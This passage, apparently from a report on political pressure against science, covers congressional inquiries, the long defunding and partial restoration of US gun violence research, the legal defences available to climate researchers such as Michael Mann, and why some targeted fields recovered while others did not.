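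Congress still asks for records, most recently from the National Academy of Sciences, which Boehlert had trusted to judge the hockey stick. On 21 April 2026 Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House science committee, and two subcommittee chairmen wrote to the Academy's president, Marcia McNutt, about an Academies committee on "attribution", the study of how far climate change has made a particular heatwave or flood more likely or more severe. Cities and states that sue oil companies rely on such research. The congressmen alleged that some of the committee's members had ties to groups that support those lawsuits, and gave the Academies until 8 May to provide all records of how they had chosen the members.

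Their concern about conflicts of interest is legitimate. The Academies get most of their money from the government, judges may rely on the committee's report, and only four of its 36 meetings had been open to the public. Under the Academies' rules, a financial conflict can disqualify a member, while other conflicts require only disclosure. But the evidence against individuals was weak. The letter named a researcher whose group's studies often appear in lawsuits, and another who had received awards for teaching judges about climate science. Almost any leading expert on attribution will have published something that a plaintiff can cite, so a strict rule against such connections would exclude most of the people who understand the subject.

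Like Barton's letters, this one was a request the Academies could negotiate over. But according to the letter's standard instructions, the committee does not recognise attorney–client privilege or exemptions under freedom of information law. If a subpoena follows, the Academies cannot count on the kind of exemption that kept Mann's emails private in Virginia.

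## Rebuilding gun violence research after 2019

In December 2019 Congress agreed to give the CDC and the NIH $25 million for research on gun violence, more than 20 years after the CDC largely abandoned the subject. Researchers could use the money quickly because some had kept working with state funds, foundation grants or no grants at all.

### What kept the field alive

Garen Wintemute, an emergency physician at the University of California, Davis, had received CDC money before 1996. After that funding stopped, he spent more than $1 million of his own to keep his research group together. In 2016 California set aside $5 million over five years for a firearm violence research center, which opened at Davis the next year with Wintemute as director. That $1 million a year was less than half of what the CDC had once spent on the subject, but Congress had no control over the money. New Jersey and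 a few other states followed, according to The Trace's *What cutting gun violence prevention research really means*.

The largest private effort was the National Collaborative on Gun Violence Research, which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures started in 2018 with $20 million. It had the RAND Corporation, a research institute, choose the projects, partly because of RAND's "reputation for objectivity and independence", according to Arnold Ventures' *Five years of firearm policy research*. RAND's role made the Collaborative harder to dismiss than donors who also paid for gun control advocacy. The Collaborative eventually spent more than $33 million on 74 projects.

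One of these studies re-examined Arthur Kellermann's question of whether a gun at home protects the people who live there. Researchers used California's handgun purchase records to follow millions of adults who did not own handguns themselves. Those who lived with a handgun owner were more than twice as likely to die by homicide as those in homes without handguns. Kellermann had relied on interviews, but these researchers could use purchase records made before the deaths. Even so, some owners may have bought a gun because their household was already in danger.

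Many other researchers had no grant at all. Megan Ranney, the dean of the Yale School of Public Health, led the study of papers from 1985 to 2022 that found almost half had no funding. *JAMA Surgery* published it in 2024, and Poitras (2024), in *Lifting of federal funding ban tied to increase in gun violence research*, gives the full breakdown:

| Funding reported | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
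| None | 869 | 47% |
| NIH | 300 | 16% |
| CDC | 197 | 11% |
| Other sources, such as private foundations | 706 | 38% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some papers had several funders. About 980 papers reported funding, and roughly seven in ten of those credited a source other than the NIH and the CDC. A doctor can write up a hospital's gunshot cases without a grant, but can hardly run a clinical trial or follow thousands of families for years without one. Researchers therefore kept publishing without funding, but this work did not replace the more expensive studies.

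### Dickey and Rosenberg

Mark Rosenberg was running the CDC's injury center when Jay Dickey persuaded Congress to restrict it, and he lost the job in 1999. The two men later became friends. In July 2012, a week after a gunman killed 12 people at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado, they published an article in The Washington Post calling for federal research on preventing firearm injuries. They argued that such research need not threaten lawful gun owners, since road safety research had saved many lives without a ban on cars.

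Dickey repeated his regrets in interviews and in a 2015 letter to a congressional task force. They had little visible effect on his party, which kept refusing President Obama's requests to fund gun violence research at the CDC. Dickey died in April 2017, before Congress agreed to fund it.

Rosenberg did not want Congress to repeal the Dickey Amendment. He told Greenberg (2018), in *Spending bill's gun research line*, that the amendment had been a compromise in 1996 that let nervous lawmakers keep funding injury prevention. He thought it could still protect members who wanted to support research without angering the NRA. Keeping the amendment made the proposal easier for Republicans to accept, because they could vote for research without lifting the ban on advocacy.

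### The 2018 clarification

On 14 February 2018 a former student killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The next day Alex Azar, the secretary of health and human services, told a House committee that the rider did not stop his department from doing research. In the explanatory statement for a $1.3 trillion spending law in March, Congress noted Azar's view that the CDC had "the authority to conduct research on the causes of gun violence".

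Stephanie Murphy, a Florida Democrat who had worked for the new language, said it "effectively repeals" the Dickey Amendment. But Daniel Webster, who directed a gun policy center at Johns Hopkins University, told Greenberg that the amendment had never forbidden gun violence research and that the lack of new money made him pessimistic. David Hemenway, a Harvard researcher, expected the gun lobby to regard the sentence as "a complete victory", because the public would move on before anyone noticed how little funding there was.

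The gun industry's trade association agreed with Webster that Congress had never barred the CDC from this research. It cited studies of lead exposure at shooting ranges and of gun violence in Wilmington, Delaware, according to The Blaze's *Congress' spending deal includes millions of dollars for federal agencies*. But CDC officials still had reason to be cautious. As recently as 2015, the House Appropriations Committee had told them that the restriction covered even data collection that might someday support limits on guns. The committee dropped that language two years later, but it could restore it and still controlled the agency's budget.

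Murphy's office suggested that the CDC could start the research at once with money from its existing programs for injury prevention and youth violence. Officials would have had to take that money from other work. Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, said the agency was ready to do the research if Congress provided more money.

### The $25 million appropriation

Democrats won control of the House in November 2018 and passed a bill the following June with $50 million for gun violence research. Republicans controlled the Senate, and the two chambers settled on half that amount for the 2020 fiscal year, $12.5 million each for the CDC and the NIH. The Dickey Amendment remained in force, and the agreement recommended a "comprehensive approach" that included crime prevention and the underlying causes of violence.

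Schumaker (2019), in *Congress agrees on historic deal to fund $25 million in gun violence*, called the $25 million the first funding in more than 20 years. It was the first money Congress had reserved for the subject in that time, but the NIH and the Justice Department had already been paying for some studies. The reservation mattered a great deal to the CDC. Ted Alcorn, who had measured the field's decline, told Schumaker that the agency needed to hear "not only you can, but you shall". Approving a gun study in 2018 would have put other programs at risk, but by 2020 officials could not refuse to fund any without ignoring Congress.

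The agency's quick return to the subject, with the rider's wording unchanged, is further evidence that fear for its budget had kept it away.

The $25 million was still a small sum. With about 40,000 gun deaths a year, that came to about $625 per death. Rosenberg pointed out that the government spent about $90 million a year studying vehicle deaths, although cars and guns killed similar numbers of people. Stark and Shah's rough model implied about $127 million a year for gun research, five times what Congress provided.

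### Massie's objection

Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who chaired the Congressional Second Amendment Caucus, told The Blaze that bias at the two agencies would make researchers compete "to cook up the most anti-gun results possible". He predicted that the new research industry would mainly justify its own existence and not fund unbiased voices.

Agencies award grants before anyone knows the results, but this only partly answers him. Reviewers can still favour applicants whose earlier work they liked, and applicants can guess which questions will appeal to reviewers. In a field with few specialists, the same people may review one another's proposals for years.

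The CDC's first awards were not much like what Massie predicted. *Here Are the Gun Violence Research Projects the CDC Is Funding*, from the gun control group Giffords, describes 16 projects. Four were about preventing suicide and another four about violence in poor city neighbourhoods, including a randomised trial of hospital programs that try to keep shooting victims from being shot again. At least five concerned children and teenagers. Many of these studies could succeed without supporting any new restriction on guns.

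The Blaze's article also cites a 2013 review by a National Academies committee, which the CDC requested after the Sandy Hook shooting, as evidence that guns are useful for self-defense. Gun rights supporters have quoted the review ever since. If the CDC had paid only for anti-gun results, this review would not exist. None of this shows that researchers sceptical of gun control had an equal chance of winning grants. Testing that would require comparing the rejected proposals with the successful ones.

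### What the money bought

From 2020 to 2022, the CDC awarded about $49 million for firearm injury research and the NIH about $100.5 million, according to Poitras. Congress had reserved $37.5 million at each agency over those three years, so the NIH appears to have added a good deal from its general budget. Compared with 2017–2019, the number of registered clinical trials rose 90 per cent and publications rose 86 per cent.

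Ranney called federal funding "a motivator and legitimator", and her team found more publications in years with more funding. But the new grants can explain only part of the rise in papers. The CDC announced its first 16 projects in the autumn of 2020 and expected them to take two or three years, so most of their results came too late to be included in the count. Gun deaths also rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which would have drawn researchers to the subject anyway, and the number of papers had been growing for years before Congress acted. The increase in trials is better evidence that the money mattered, because trials are expensive and researchers normally register them before they start.

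The number of new researchers who joined the field is harder to determine. In 2017 the NIH gave nearly $5 million to a group led by the University of Michigan to study gun injuries among children, partly to train younger researchers. The university opened an institute for firearm injury research in 2021, and the field held its first national conference in 2022. These are signs of growth, but it would be more useful to know how many people who won their first grant after 2019 still study gun violence.

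### Whether the recovery has held

WCLK (2025) reported that the CDC's injury center had a budget of more than $700 million, most of which went to state health departments, universities and community organisations. Firearm research accounted for less than 2 per cent of it. In April 2025 the Trump administration laid off about three-quarters of the staff in the center's Division of Violence Prevention and most of the team behind a public database of deaths and injuries, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Gun violence prevention efforts and research the Trump admin has targeted*.

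More layoffs followed in October. An anonymous source in Axios' *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025) said that about 250 of the center's roughly 700 employees remained. *Safe States Applauds Bipartisan Call for Secretary Robert F. Kennedy, Jr* (2026), from the Safe States Alliance, an association of injury prevention professionals, put the number at just under 400 in September 2026. The numbers probably differ because the government reversed some of the October layoffs. Even by the higher count, the center had lost more than 45 per cent of its staff in under two years.

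The administration was cutting the CDC as a whole, so these losses don't prove a campaign against gun research. But it also closed the White House Office of Gun Violence Prevention within two days of taking office and later removed the surgeon general's advisory on gun violence. Some researchers also lost grants. Truthout reported that the 2025 terminations affected an NIH-funded study of firearm risks in Asian American communities.

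Hemenway expects these cuts to do more harm than the earlier freeze, because they affect research on every kind of injury. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Gun violence and injury prevention efforts stymied by federal funding cuts*, he also says that the CDC's data system for non-fatal gun injuries is disappearing. It was the best source on how many of these injuries come from assaults, accidents or self-harm. In the 1990s, CDC officials had given up gun research to protect the rest of the center. In 2025, the administration proposed closing the entire center anyway, CT Mirror reported.

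Congress kept funding for firearm research at the previous year's level for fiscal 2026. The House committee's bill had provided nothing, according to Giffords' *House Republicans defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2025), but the final law followed the Senate committee's bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary*, written by its Democrats, says negotiators also removed a House clause banning gun research and required the health department to support enough staff to run the CDC's programs. The center's losses by September suggest that this requirement has achieved little so far.

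Private and state funders, which had supported the field during the earlier freeze, were also pulling back. In January 2026, RAND ended Gun Policy in America, its ten-year review of the evidence on gun laws (RAND, 2026). It is also closing the National Collaborative, whose three grants for studies of "red flag" laws, awarded in November 2025, were probably its last. Andrew Morral, who led both projects, said that federal cuts in many fields had increased competition for donors' money and that there were "very few willing to wade into the trouble they might face" for supporting this subject, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *RAND ends 2 gun violence research initiatives* (2026). In New Jersey, a Democratic governor proposed cutting the state center's budget by a third in 2025. Hemenway's center, which once relied heavily on the CDC, now depends on foundations.

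By 2022 the field's funding and output had passed their pre-1996 levels, and it had probably gained new researchers. Funding in the federal budget has held up in 2026, but the CDC has far fewer people left to award and supervise grants and to collect the data that other researchers use. The damage will be slow to show up in publications, because papers from earlier grants will keep appearing for several years.

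The appropriation is also at risk again. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a fiscal 2027 bill by 34 votes to 28, along party lines (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC*). The committee's Democrats say it would eliminate the CDC's $12.5 million for firearm research, and Giffords' *House Republicans advance bill to defund critical gun violence prevention programs* (2026) puts the total loss at the full $25 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 16 November, and the final budget is still unsettled.

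## Legal defense funds, universities and scientific societies

Garen Wintemute could keep his gun research group going with his own money because it lacked only funding, but Michael Mann needed lawyers. A researcher under attack can seek help from a legal defense fund, her university or her discipline's scientific societies, and she can also go to court herself.

### The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund

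Mann first needed his own lawyer because of a deal his former university had made. In 2011, when the American Tradition Institute was seeking his emails, the University of Virginia agreed to let the group's lawyers inspect even the messages the university considered exempt, provided the lawyers kept them confidential. Mann asked to join the case. That November the judge let him join and allowed the university to back out of the deal.

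To help with his legal bills, Scott Mandia, who taught at a community college in New York, and the photographer Joshua Wolfe began collecting donations, an effort that became the Climate Science Legal Defense Fund (CSLDF). In a CSLDF retrospective (2026), Wolfe recalls that the first foundation grant came only after years of volunteer work and cheques for $10, $25 or $100. Larger donors followed, including the Packard Foundation, whose *Climate Science Legal Defense Fund* page lists four grants worth $412,500.

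The fund's main service is free, confidential advice. Its lawyers also publish guides to open records laws, train scientists at conferences and find outside lawyers who will work for free. They occasionally go to court. In 2026 they sued the EPA on behalf of a drinking water expert whom the agency had fired after she signed a petition against its policies, according to CSLDF's *2026 Impact Report* (2026).

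The fund spent only $414,719 in 2024, about 43 per cent of it on salaries, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Climate Science Legal Defense Fund*. The University of Virginia spent more than that on resisting Ken Cuccinelli alone, so the fund could not pay for even one long lawsuit of that kind without donated legal work. Its income in 2024 was 37 per cent below its 2018 peak, while demand was rising quickly. It helped a record 72 people in 2025, according to CSLDF's *15 Years of Defending Science* (2026). The fund has since hired more lawyers, which suggests that donations have picked up.

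Client numbers don't show how many clients would have done just as well without help. In August 2026 a Michigan judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking the emails of Rachel Rothschild, a law professor whose work had helped states draft laws that charge fossil fuel companies for climate damage. CSLDF's *August update* (2026) calls the dismissal a victory and says the fund was part of her legal team. But the defendant, the University of Michigan, had its own lawyers, and nobody can say how much the fund contributed.

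The fund probably does the most good before a researcher makes a mistake that a lawyer can't repair. Phil Jones, for example, asked colleagues to delete their emails. That request did him more lasting damage than anything he had written about tree rings, and any competent lawyer would have told him not to send it.

### Whose records and whose lawyers

UC Davis' *What is this guide and how does it apply to me?* explains that the university must follow California's public records law because it is a state institution. When someone requests a researcher's emails, the researcher usually searches her own files, but the university decides which exemptions to claim and whether to defend them in court.

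The University of California's lawyers represent the Regents, its governing board, according to UC Merced's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They also represent employees acting within the scope of their jobs, but not in a personal capacity. If a researcher confides something embarrassing to one of these lawyers, the university can generally decide whether to keep it secret. The Climate Science Legal Defense Fund (CSLDF) therefore offers separate advice to scientists whose legal interests differ from their institution's, according to its *Legal Services*.

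A university and its researchers often have the same interests. The University of California fought to keep Stanton Glantz's tobacco papers, and the University of Virginia eventually won the ruling that protected Mann's emails. But a university also has to consider its legal costs, its relations with the legislature and thousands of other employees. Jeff Ruch, whose group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) backed the defense fund early on, warned in PEER's *Climate Science Legal Defense Fund Gets New Backing* (2012) that universities "may be disinclined to resist corporate fishing expeditions".

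Universities have more reason to give in when requests keep coming. Since 2024, researchers have reported at least 30 requests at 13 public universities for correspondence about climate attribution, according to a Russian summary of a Nature investigation, *Климатологи в США получили десятки запросов на переписку об исследованиях изменения климата* (2026). One University of California researcher had received five in a year. These requests are legal and cheap to send, but the university has to pay people to search and review the messages. Private universities are exempt from open records laws, but not from subpoenas. In November 2026 CSLDF drew attention to a report that Exxon had subpoenaed scientists in a lawsuit over plastics.

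Federal money is a bigger source of conflict. The Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding in 2025 and opened investigations into 75 institutions. Noel Healy, who studies outside influence on universities, says in Mother Jones' *How corporate influencers facilitated Trump's assault on climate research* (2026) that some universities closed programs before the government asked, hoping to avoid becoming targets. He doesn't name them there, so the claim is hard to check, but a university with hundreds of millions of dollars in federal grants has an obvious incentive to avoid a public fight over one small project.

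The researcher who ran that project might well want to fight. In June 2025 a group of University of California researchers sued the Trump administration for terminating their grants, but the university did not join as a plaintiff. Less than three weeks later, a federal judge ordered several agencies, including the NSF, to restore the grants while the case continued.

### What scientific societies have achieved

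A scientific society can speak for a whole discipline without exposing any one member. The easiest step it can take is to issue a public statement, but there is little evidence that statements work. When Joe Barton demanded Mann's records in 2005, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) wrote to him in protest. Barton issued no subpoena, but Sherwood Boehlert, a committee chairman in his own party, was also attacking him, and Boehlert's objections probably had more influence.

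Lobbying has a better record, though societies tend to succeed more in private negotiations than in public votes. After the House came within two votes of cancelling sexual behaviour grants in July 2003, the Consortium of Social Science Associations and the American Psychological Association organised other groups into the Coalition to Protect Research, which briefed congressional staff on why the NIH funded such work. In September 2004 the House still passed an amendment by Randy Neugebauer, a Texas Republican, to stop the funding of two psychology grants, but House and Senate negotiators later dropped it.

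The transfer of money from sex surveys to abstinence programs in 1991 ended the same way. Few members want to defend an odd-sounding study on camera, but they can quietly drop an amendment in a closed negotiation. A society's briefings are most likely to matter in those negotiations, though outsiders can't see whether they did. The coalition may therefore deserve some credit for the grants that survived, but it did not prevent the chilling effect that Joanna Kempner's survey later found.

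Political scientists' fight against Tom Coburn is closer to a test of whether lobbying works, because he attacked the same program twice and the American Political Science Association opposed him both times with much the same arguments. The Senate rejected his ban by 62 votes to 36 in 2009 but accepted a softer version in 2013. The association had about a month to rally its members the first time and about a week the second. The deadline for the 2013 spending bill also made senators more willing to compromise. If lobbying helped in 2009, its success depended heavily on the association having enough time and senators not being rushed.

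The association and its allies then pressed Congress to drop the restriction, which it did in January 2014. Barbara Mikulski, who led the Senate committee that helped write the new spending law, may have needed little persuading, since she had negotiated the softer wording.

The Golden Goose Award was an attempt to change how politicians talk about research. Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat, proposed it as an answer to William Proxmire's Golden Fleece, and the AAAS and several university associations launched it in 2012. It honours federally funded work that sounded odd or obscure but later proved valuable. One of the first awards went to scientists who had studied what makes a jellyfish glow and found a protein that biologists now use to watch processes inside living cells. In 2016 an award went to the founders of Add Health, the study that Congress had ordered to replace the cancelled survey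 of teenagers.

The award gives supporters of research a story as short as a mocking press release. But the Senate accepted Coburn's amendment six months after the first ceremony, and there is no good evidence that the award has changed a vote. It also does little to help a researcher under attack now, because the benefits of her work may take decades to appear.

Societies also lobby for science as a whole. More than 120 members of the American Physical Society held over 130 meetings with congressional offices on its 2026 visits day. APS News (2026) calls the impact of such efforts "difficult to quantify", but found some hope in the Senate committee's spending bills for fiscal 2026. Congress later rejected most of the NSF cuts the White House had requested. Many universities, companies and home-state interests wanted the same result, so the physicists can claim only part of the credit. Protecting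 the NSF's budget also doesn't guarantee funding for a particular field. The agency terminated its misinformation grants in April 2025 without any cut from Congress.

### Mann's defamation suit

In July 2012 Rand Simberg wrote on the Competitive Enterprise Institute's blog that Pennsylvania State University had covered up Mann's misconduct, as it had covered up the crimes of Jerry Sandusky, a football coach who had sexually abused children. Mark Steyn quoted Simberg on National Review's website and called the hockey stick graph "fraudulent". Mann sued both writers and both publishers that October in Washington, D.C.

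A scientist who sues in the District of Columbia is subject to its law against "SLAPPs", lawsuits meant to silence people on public issues. A defendant can ask for early dismissal, and the plaintiff must then show that he is likely to win, as Mondaq's *DC Court Of Appeals Provides Key Guidance On Anti-SLAPP Dismissals* explains. Mann was a public figure, unlike Ronald Hutchinson in his suit against Proxmire, so he also had to prove actual malice.

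Mann passed the early test, but the appeals over it lasted until November 2019, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The trial judge removed the two publishers from the case in 2021. In February 2024 a jury found that Simberg and Steyn had defamed Mann. It awarded him $1 from each for the harm he had suffered and just over $1 million in punitive damages, nearly all of it from Steyn.

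The later orders went mostly against Mann. The jury's awards and National Review's fees given below come from *Mann v. Steyn* (Menton, 2026), a blog post hostile to Mann. The other amounts come from the Climate Litigation Database's *Mann v. National Review, Inc*.

| Date | Order | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Simberg and Steyn pay Mann for harm | $2 |
| February 2024 | Simberg pays Mann punitive damages | $1,000 |
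| February 2024 | Steyn pays Mann punitive damages | $1,000,000, cut to $5,000 in March 2025 |
| January 2025 | Mann pays National Review's legal costs | $540,820 (National Review later dropped the claim) |
| May 2025 | Mann pays legal costs of the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Simberg | $477,351 |
| January 2026 | Mann pays Simberg and Steyn sanctions | $28,168 |

On these figures, Mann is due $6,002 and owes about $505,500, not counting his own legal fees. The judge, Alfred Irving, called the original award against Steyn "grossly excessive", but refused to overturn the defamation verdict or grant a new trial.

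The sanctions concerned the grants Mann said he had lost. His lawyers showed the jury a chart that listed one loss as $9,713,924 when the correct figure was $112,000. They argued that cross-examination had exposed the errors and that jurors could decide which numbers were right. Irving found this hard to believe and held Mann responsible along with his lawyers.

Even with an accurate chart, Mann would have had to prove that the posts caused his losses. He testified that his grants had fallen from $3.5 million a year to $500,000. Simberg's lawyer answered that Mann had stopped applying for grants, according to Legal Newsline's *Judge says climate scientist misled jury, orders penalty*. Ellen Berscheid and Elaine Hatfield had the same difficulty with the Golden Fleece, since reviewers who reject a proposal rarely say that a press release influenced them. The $1 awards suggest that the jury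 believed Mann had been wronged but had not proved a financial loss.

These amounts may still change on appeal. The January 2026 order appears to have settled the last motions before the trial judge, so appeals can now proceed, and the Climate Litigation Database lists no appeal ruling since the trial.

Many supporters of free speech disliked the suit from the start. News organisations and the American Civil Liberties Union backed the defendants' attempt to have it dismissed early. Justice Samuel Alito, who wanted the Supreme Court to hear the case in 2019, wrote that standing trial is "no small burden" even for a speaker who eventually wins.

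Scientists have a selfish reason to share this concern, because opponents can sue them too. CSLDF's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) says that the fund helped several researchers threatened with defamation suits that year. The anti-SLAPP law and the actual malice rule, which made Mann's case slow and expensive, also protect a misinformation researcher who publicly accuses a politician of spreading falsehoods.

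### The challenge to the visa policy

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR), which brings together academics, journalists and civil society groups, sued the government in March 2026 and asked the court to suspend its visa policy. The government had already begun to enforce the policy. In December 2025 the State Department acted against five Europeans, including Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate and lives in the United States as a permanent resident. Ahmed sued on his own behalf, and within days a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him, but the order did not protect anyone else.

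CITR first had to establish standing, which Missouri and Louisiana had failed to do in their own case. This required showing an injury from the policy, and CITR pointed to its members' halted projects and their reluctance to speak publicly. Judge James Boasberg accepted that these effects had harmed the coalition itself, Tagliasacchi and Snyder report. CITR could therefore sue in its own name, and frightened researchers didn't have to identify themselves to the government as plaintiffs.

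Evidence of a chilling effect helped get this case into court, as well as documenting the damage. Targeted researchers therefore have a practical reason to write down which projects they drop and why.

Boasberg then considered whether the policy discriminated by viewpoint, which the First Amendment almost never allows. The policy threatened noncitizens whose work favoured more moderation of social media, but not those who campaigned for less. The government replied that it was protecting Americans from censorship by foreign officials. Boasberg agreed that the government might have a legitimate interest in keeping out officials who had censored Americans. But the policy also covered academics and fact-checkers, and he found that it probably violated the First Amendment.

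The July 2026 decision was a stay, which suspends the policy until the court reaches a final judgment. The government can appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, which does not always uphold stays. In August that court vacated another judge's nationwide stay of a policy on the rapid removal of immigrants (Setty, 2026, *DC Circ. Erases Stay Of Feds' Parolee Quick-Removal Policy*). The legal issues were different, but a noncitizen deciding whether to begin a three-year project on content moderation would be unwise to count on the July stay lasting three years.

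### Cost, speed and reach

| Protection | Cost | Time | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSLDF's advice | $414,719 for all its work in 2024, free to clients | Can begin before a lawsuit | 72 people in 2025 |
| University of Virginia against Cuccinelli | Over $500,000 | About two years | Mann, and public universities in Virginia |
| Lobbying against the Coburn amendment | Staff and members' time | Ten months until it lapsed | Political scientists seeking NSF grants |
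| Mann's defamation suit | About $505,500 owed, plus his own lawyers | More than 13 years so far | Mann |
| CITR's visa lawsuit | Non-profit lawyers' time | Four months to a stay | Noncitizens who study or work on content moderation |

CITR's suit did the most for the most people in the least time. But it had an unusually easy target, because the government had announced a general policy that openly favoured one side of a debate, and a single ruling could suspend that policy for everyone. Most of the attacks in the earlier cases were harder to challenge this way. Jim Jordan's letters were requests, the CDC chose to stop funding gun research, and officials who end a grant rarely admit to disliking the research's conclusions.

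Even a quick lawsuit can come too late to keep researchers in a field. Fourteen months passed between the announcement of the visa policy and the stay, long enough for a doctoral student to choose another subject.

Cancelled grants are even harder to recover through the courts. In June 2025, the American Public Health Association and other plaintiffs persuaded a federal judge that the NIH had terminated grants unlawfully. That August, the Supreme Court voted five to four to let the terminations stand for the time being. It held that such claims probably belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order an agency to revive a grant. Researchers who can show viewpoint discrimination may still be able to sue in an ordinary federal court. Others may have to sue for payment, and their staff will probably have found other jobs by the time they win.

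## Why some fields recovered and others did not

Political scientists regained access to NSF money after ten months, while gun violence researchers waited more than 20 years for Congress to set money aside for them again. Secondhand smoke researchers kept working throughout the tobacco industry's campaign, and cities used their findings to ban indoor smoking. The table compares the six cases.

| Field | Instrument | Length of the restriction | Measured damage | What changed | Condition in 2026 |
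|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science with foundation support | Investigating funders | None, but two inquiries in 1952–1954 | 9% of social scientists had toned down their writing by 1955, for all reasons | Democrats took the House in 1955 and did not renew the inquiry | Far larger; foundations kept their tax exemption |
| Behavioural and political science | Ridicule, then a rider | Ten months, 2013–2014 | One cancelled round of proposals | Congress left the rider out of its next full spending law | No rider, but the NSF ended some grants in 2025 |
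| Sexual behaviour and HIV | Listing grants | None | 51% of surveyed targets removed words; 24% changed or dropped studies | The NIH defended every grant | The NIH has cancelled some grants; courts restored a few |
| Secondhand smoke | Disputing the evidence | None, but a lawsuit in 1993–2002 | None measured for the whole field | More studies, then the industry's own files | Finding widely accepted; the CDC's smoking office lost its staff in 2025 |
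| Gun violence | Budget cut and rider | 1996–2019 for the money; the rider remains | CDC spending on the subject down 96% by 2012 | Congress reserved $25 million a year | Money kept, but the CDC's injury center has lost over 45% of its staff |
| Climate science | Demanding emails and data | None | Legal fees of over $500,000 in one case; no measured loss of output | Virginia's courts protected emails; independent studies agreed | Authors of the national assessment dismissed; EPA finding withdrawn |

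The damage column mixes survey answers, budgets and legal bills, so readers cannot use it to rank the fields by how much damage they suffered. An empty entry may only mean that nobody looked for damage.

### Survival, recovery and influence

A field survives if people stay in it and keep publishing. It recovers when its funding, new entrants and output return to their earlier levels. It has influence if officials act on its findings. Fields often meet only some of these conditions.

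Gun violence research survived for years before it recovered. Gurrey (2020), in *Firearm Injury and Violence Research Articles in Health Sciences by Funding Status*, counted 812 studies in health journals between 2000 and 2019. The yearly number rose from 11 in 2008 to 162 in 2019, before the new federal money arrived. The share of papers that reported any funding fell from 87.5 per cent in 2000 to 55.6 per cent in 2019. But because the yearly total more than tripled between those years, the number of funded papers still rose, from at most 47 to about 90, while papers without declared funding grew faster.

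Sex researchers kept their funding after 2003 but stopped studying some topics, a harm that a budget table would not show. Something similar is happening now, though researchers have less choice. A Northwestern University project called "Improving Measurement of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity" had to become one about "Demographic Factors", according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Trump Official Touted Defunding of LGBTQ+ Health Studies Amid Broader Federal Cuts*. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats say the House's 2027 bill would also cut the CDC's domestic HIV prevention and research by more than $800 million.

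Even a budget that Congress has protected may not reach researchers on time. Congress rejected President Trump's proposal to cut the NIH by about 40 per cent in 2026. Yet by early July the agency was 42 days behind its usual pace in committing money to projects, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). It had committed roughly half its budget with three-quarters of the fiscal year gone. Jennifer Troyer, who oversaw grants at one of the NIH's institutes until the end of 2025, described a new layer of review as a "black hole". Awards she had signed were stopped because the health department or the White House objected.

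The NIH has also begun paying for some grants in full in the first year, which leaves less money for other awards. COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that Congress feared applicants' success rates would fall sharply and tried to limit the practice. Newcomers probably have the most to lose, because they have no earlier grant to support them. The numbers of awards and first-time winners are therefore a better measure of recovery than the spending law.

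A field can influence policy while under attack, and good funding does not guarantee that influence. Research on secondhand smoke had a great deal of influence while the tobacco industry was still suing the EPA. Climate scientists have had far more money than gun researchers for decades, yet the EPA still withdrew its finding on greenhouse gases. Attackers who cannot stop a policy may still delay it. Stephan Lewandowsky, Michael Mann and three other targets of attacks argue in an Association for Psychological Science article that the tobacco industry's pressure delayed measures that would have saved lives. Counts of grants or papers do not show such delays.

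### Elections, shocks and allies

A new majority lets a field's supporters write the spending bill, but they still have to care enough about a small program to fight for it. Democrats won the House in November 2018, and gun violence research got its $25 million the following year. But Democrats had also controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2010, and they kept renewing the Dickey Amendment. Political science recovered without a change of control, when the same Congress that had accepted Tom Coburn's restriction dropped it. In early 2026 a Republican Congress kept the gun research money, although the president and the House bill had both proposed ending the CDC's half, COSSA reports.

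Shocking events have an equally mixed record of helping research recover. Congress refused to fund research after the Sandy Hook shooting. According to Gurrey, senators also tried and failed in 2016 to remove the Dickey Amendment and reserve $10 million for the CDC. Congress did clarify the amendment soon after the Parkland shooting. AIDS killed many more people than any shooting, but the government still cancelled surveys that might have helped slow it.

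It is also unclear whether a shooting started the revival in gun research. When Chien and colleagues combined their three groups of disciplines, they estimated that the turning point came in 2011, a year before the Sandy Hook shooting. Either the revival began before the shooting or the estimate is slightly off.

Allies in the hostile party have helped most when their office gave them power over the issue. Sherwood Boehlert could ask the National Research Council to examine the hockey stick temperature graph because he chaired a committee. Ralph Regula was managing the spending bill when he opposed Patrick Toomey's amendment, which lost by two votes. Alex Azar ran the health department when he said that gun research was legal. Jay Dickey had been out of Congress for more than a decade when he called for gun research, and his party took little notice. Michael Castle was still in the House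 when he tried to restore the CDC's money in 1996, but he also failed.

Speaking up can also be politically risky. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his seat after voicing concern about global warming. In the essay *Support Scientists Who Stand Up*, Hotez and Mann (2025) blame Koch Industries, a fossil fuel company, for backing his opponents. Inglis had also voted for the unpopular 2008 bank bailout, so climate was probably not the only reason he lost, but other Republicans could still take his defeat as a warning.

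### Outside money, courts and narrow rules

Outside money better explains why gun research survived than why it recovered. Of the 453 papers in Gurrey's sample that named a funder, 238 named a philanthropic one and 232 a federal one, with some naming both. State and local governments supported only 34. The Joyce Foundation in Chicago supported 124 of the 453 papers, more than a quarter, so the field depended heavily on one organisation's continued interest.

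Kinsey's case shows the danger of relying on private donors, since his main foundation was itself investigated and stopped funding him. The foundations behind the Chicago sex survey could afford only a much smaller study than the team had planned. Donors can keep specialists employed through a bad decade if the attackers have not frightened them too, but they have rarely been able to match what the government used to spend.

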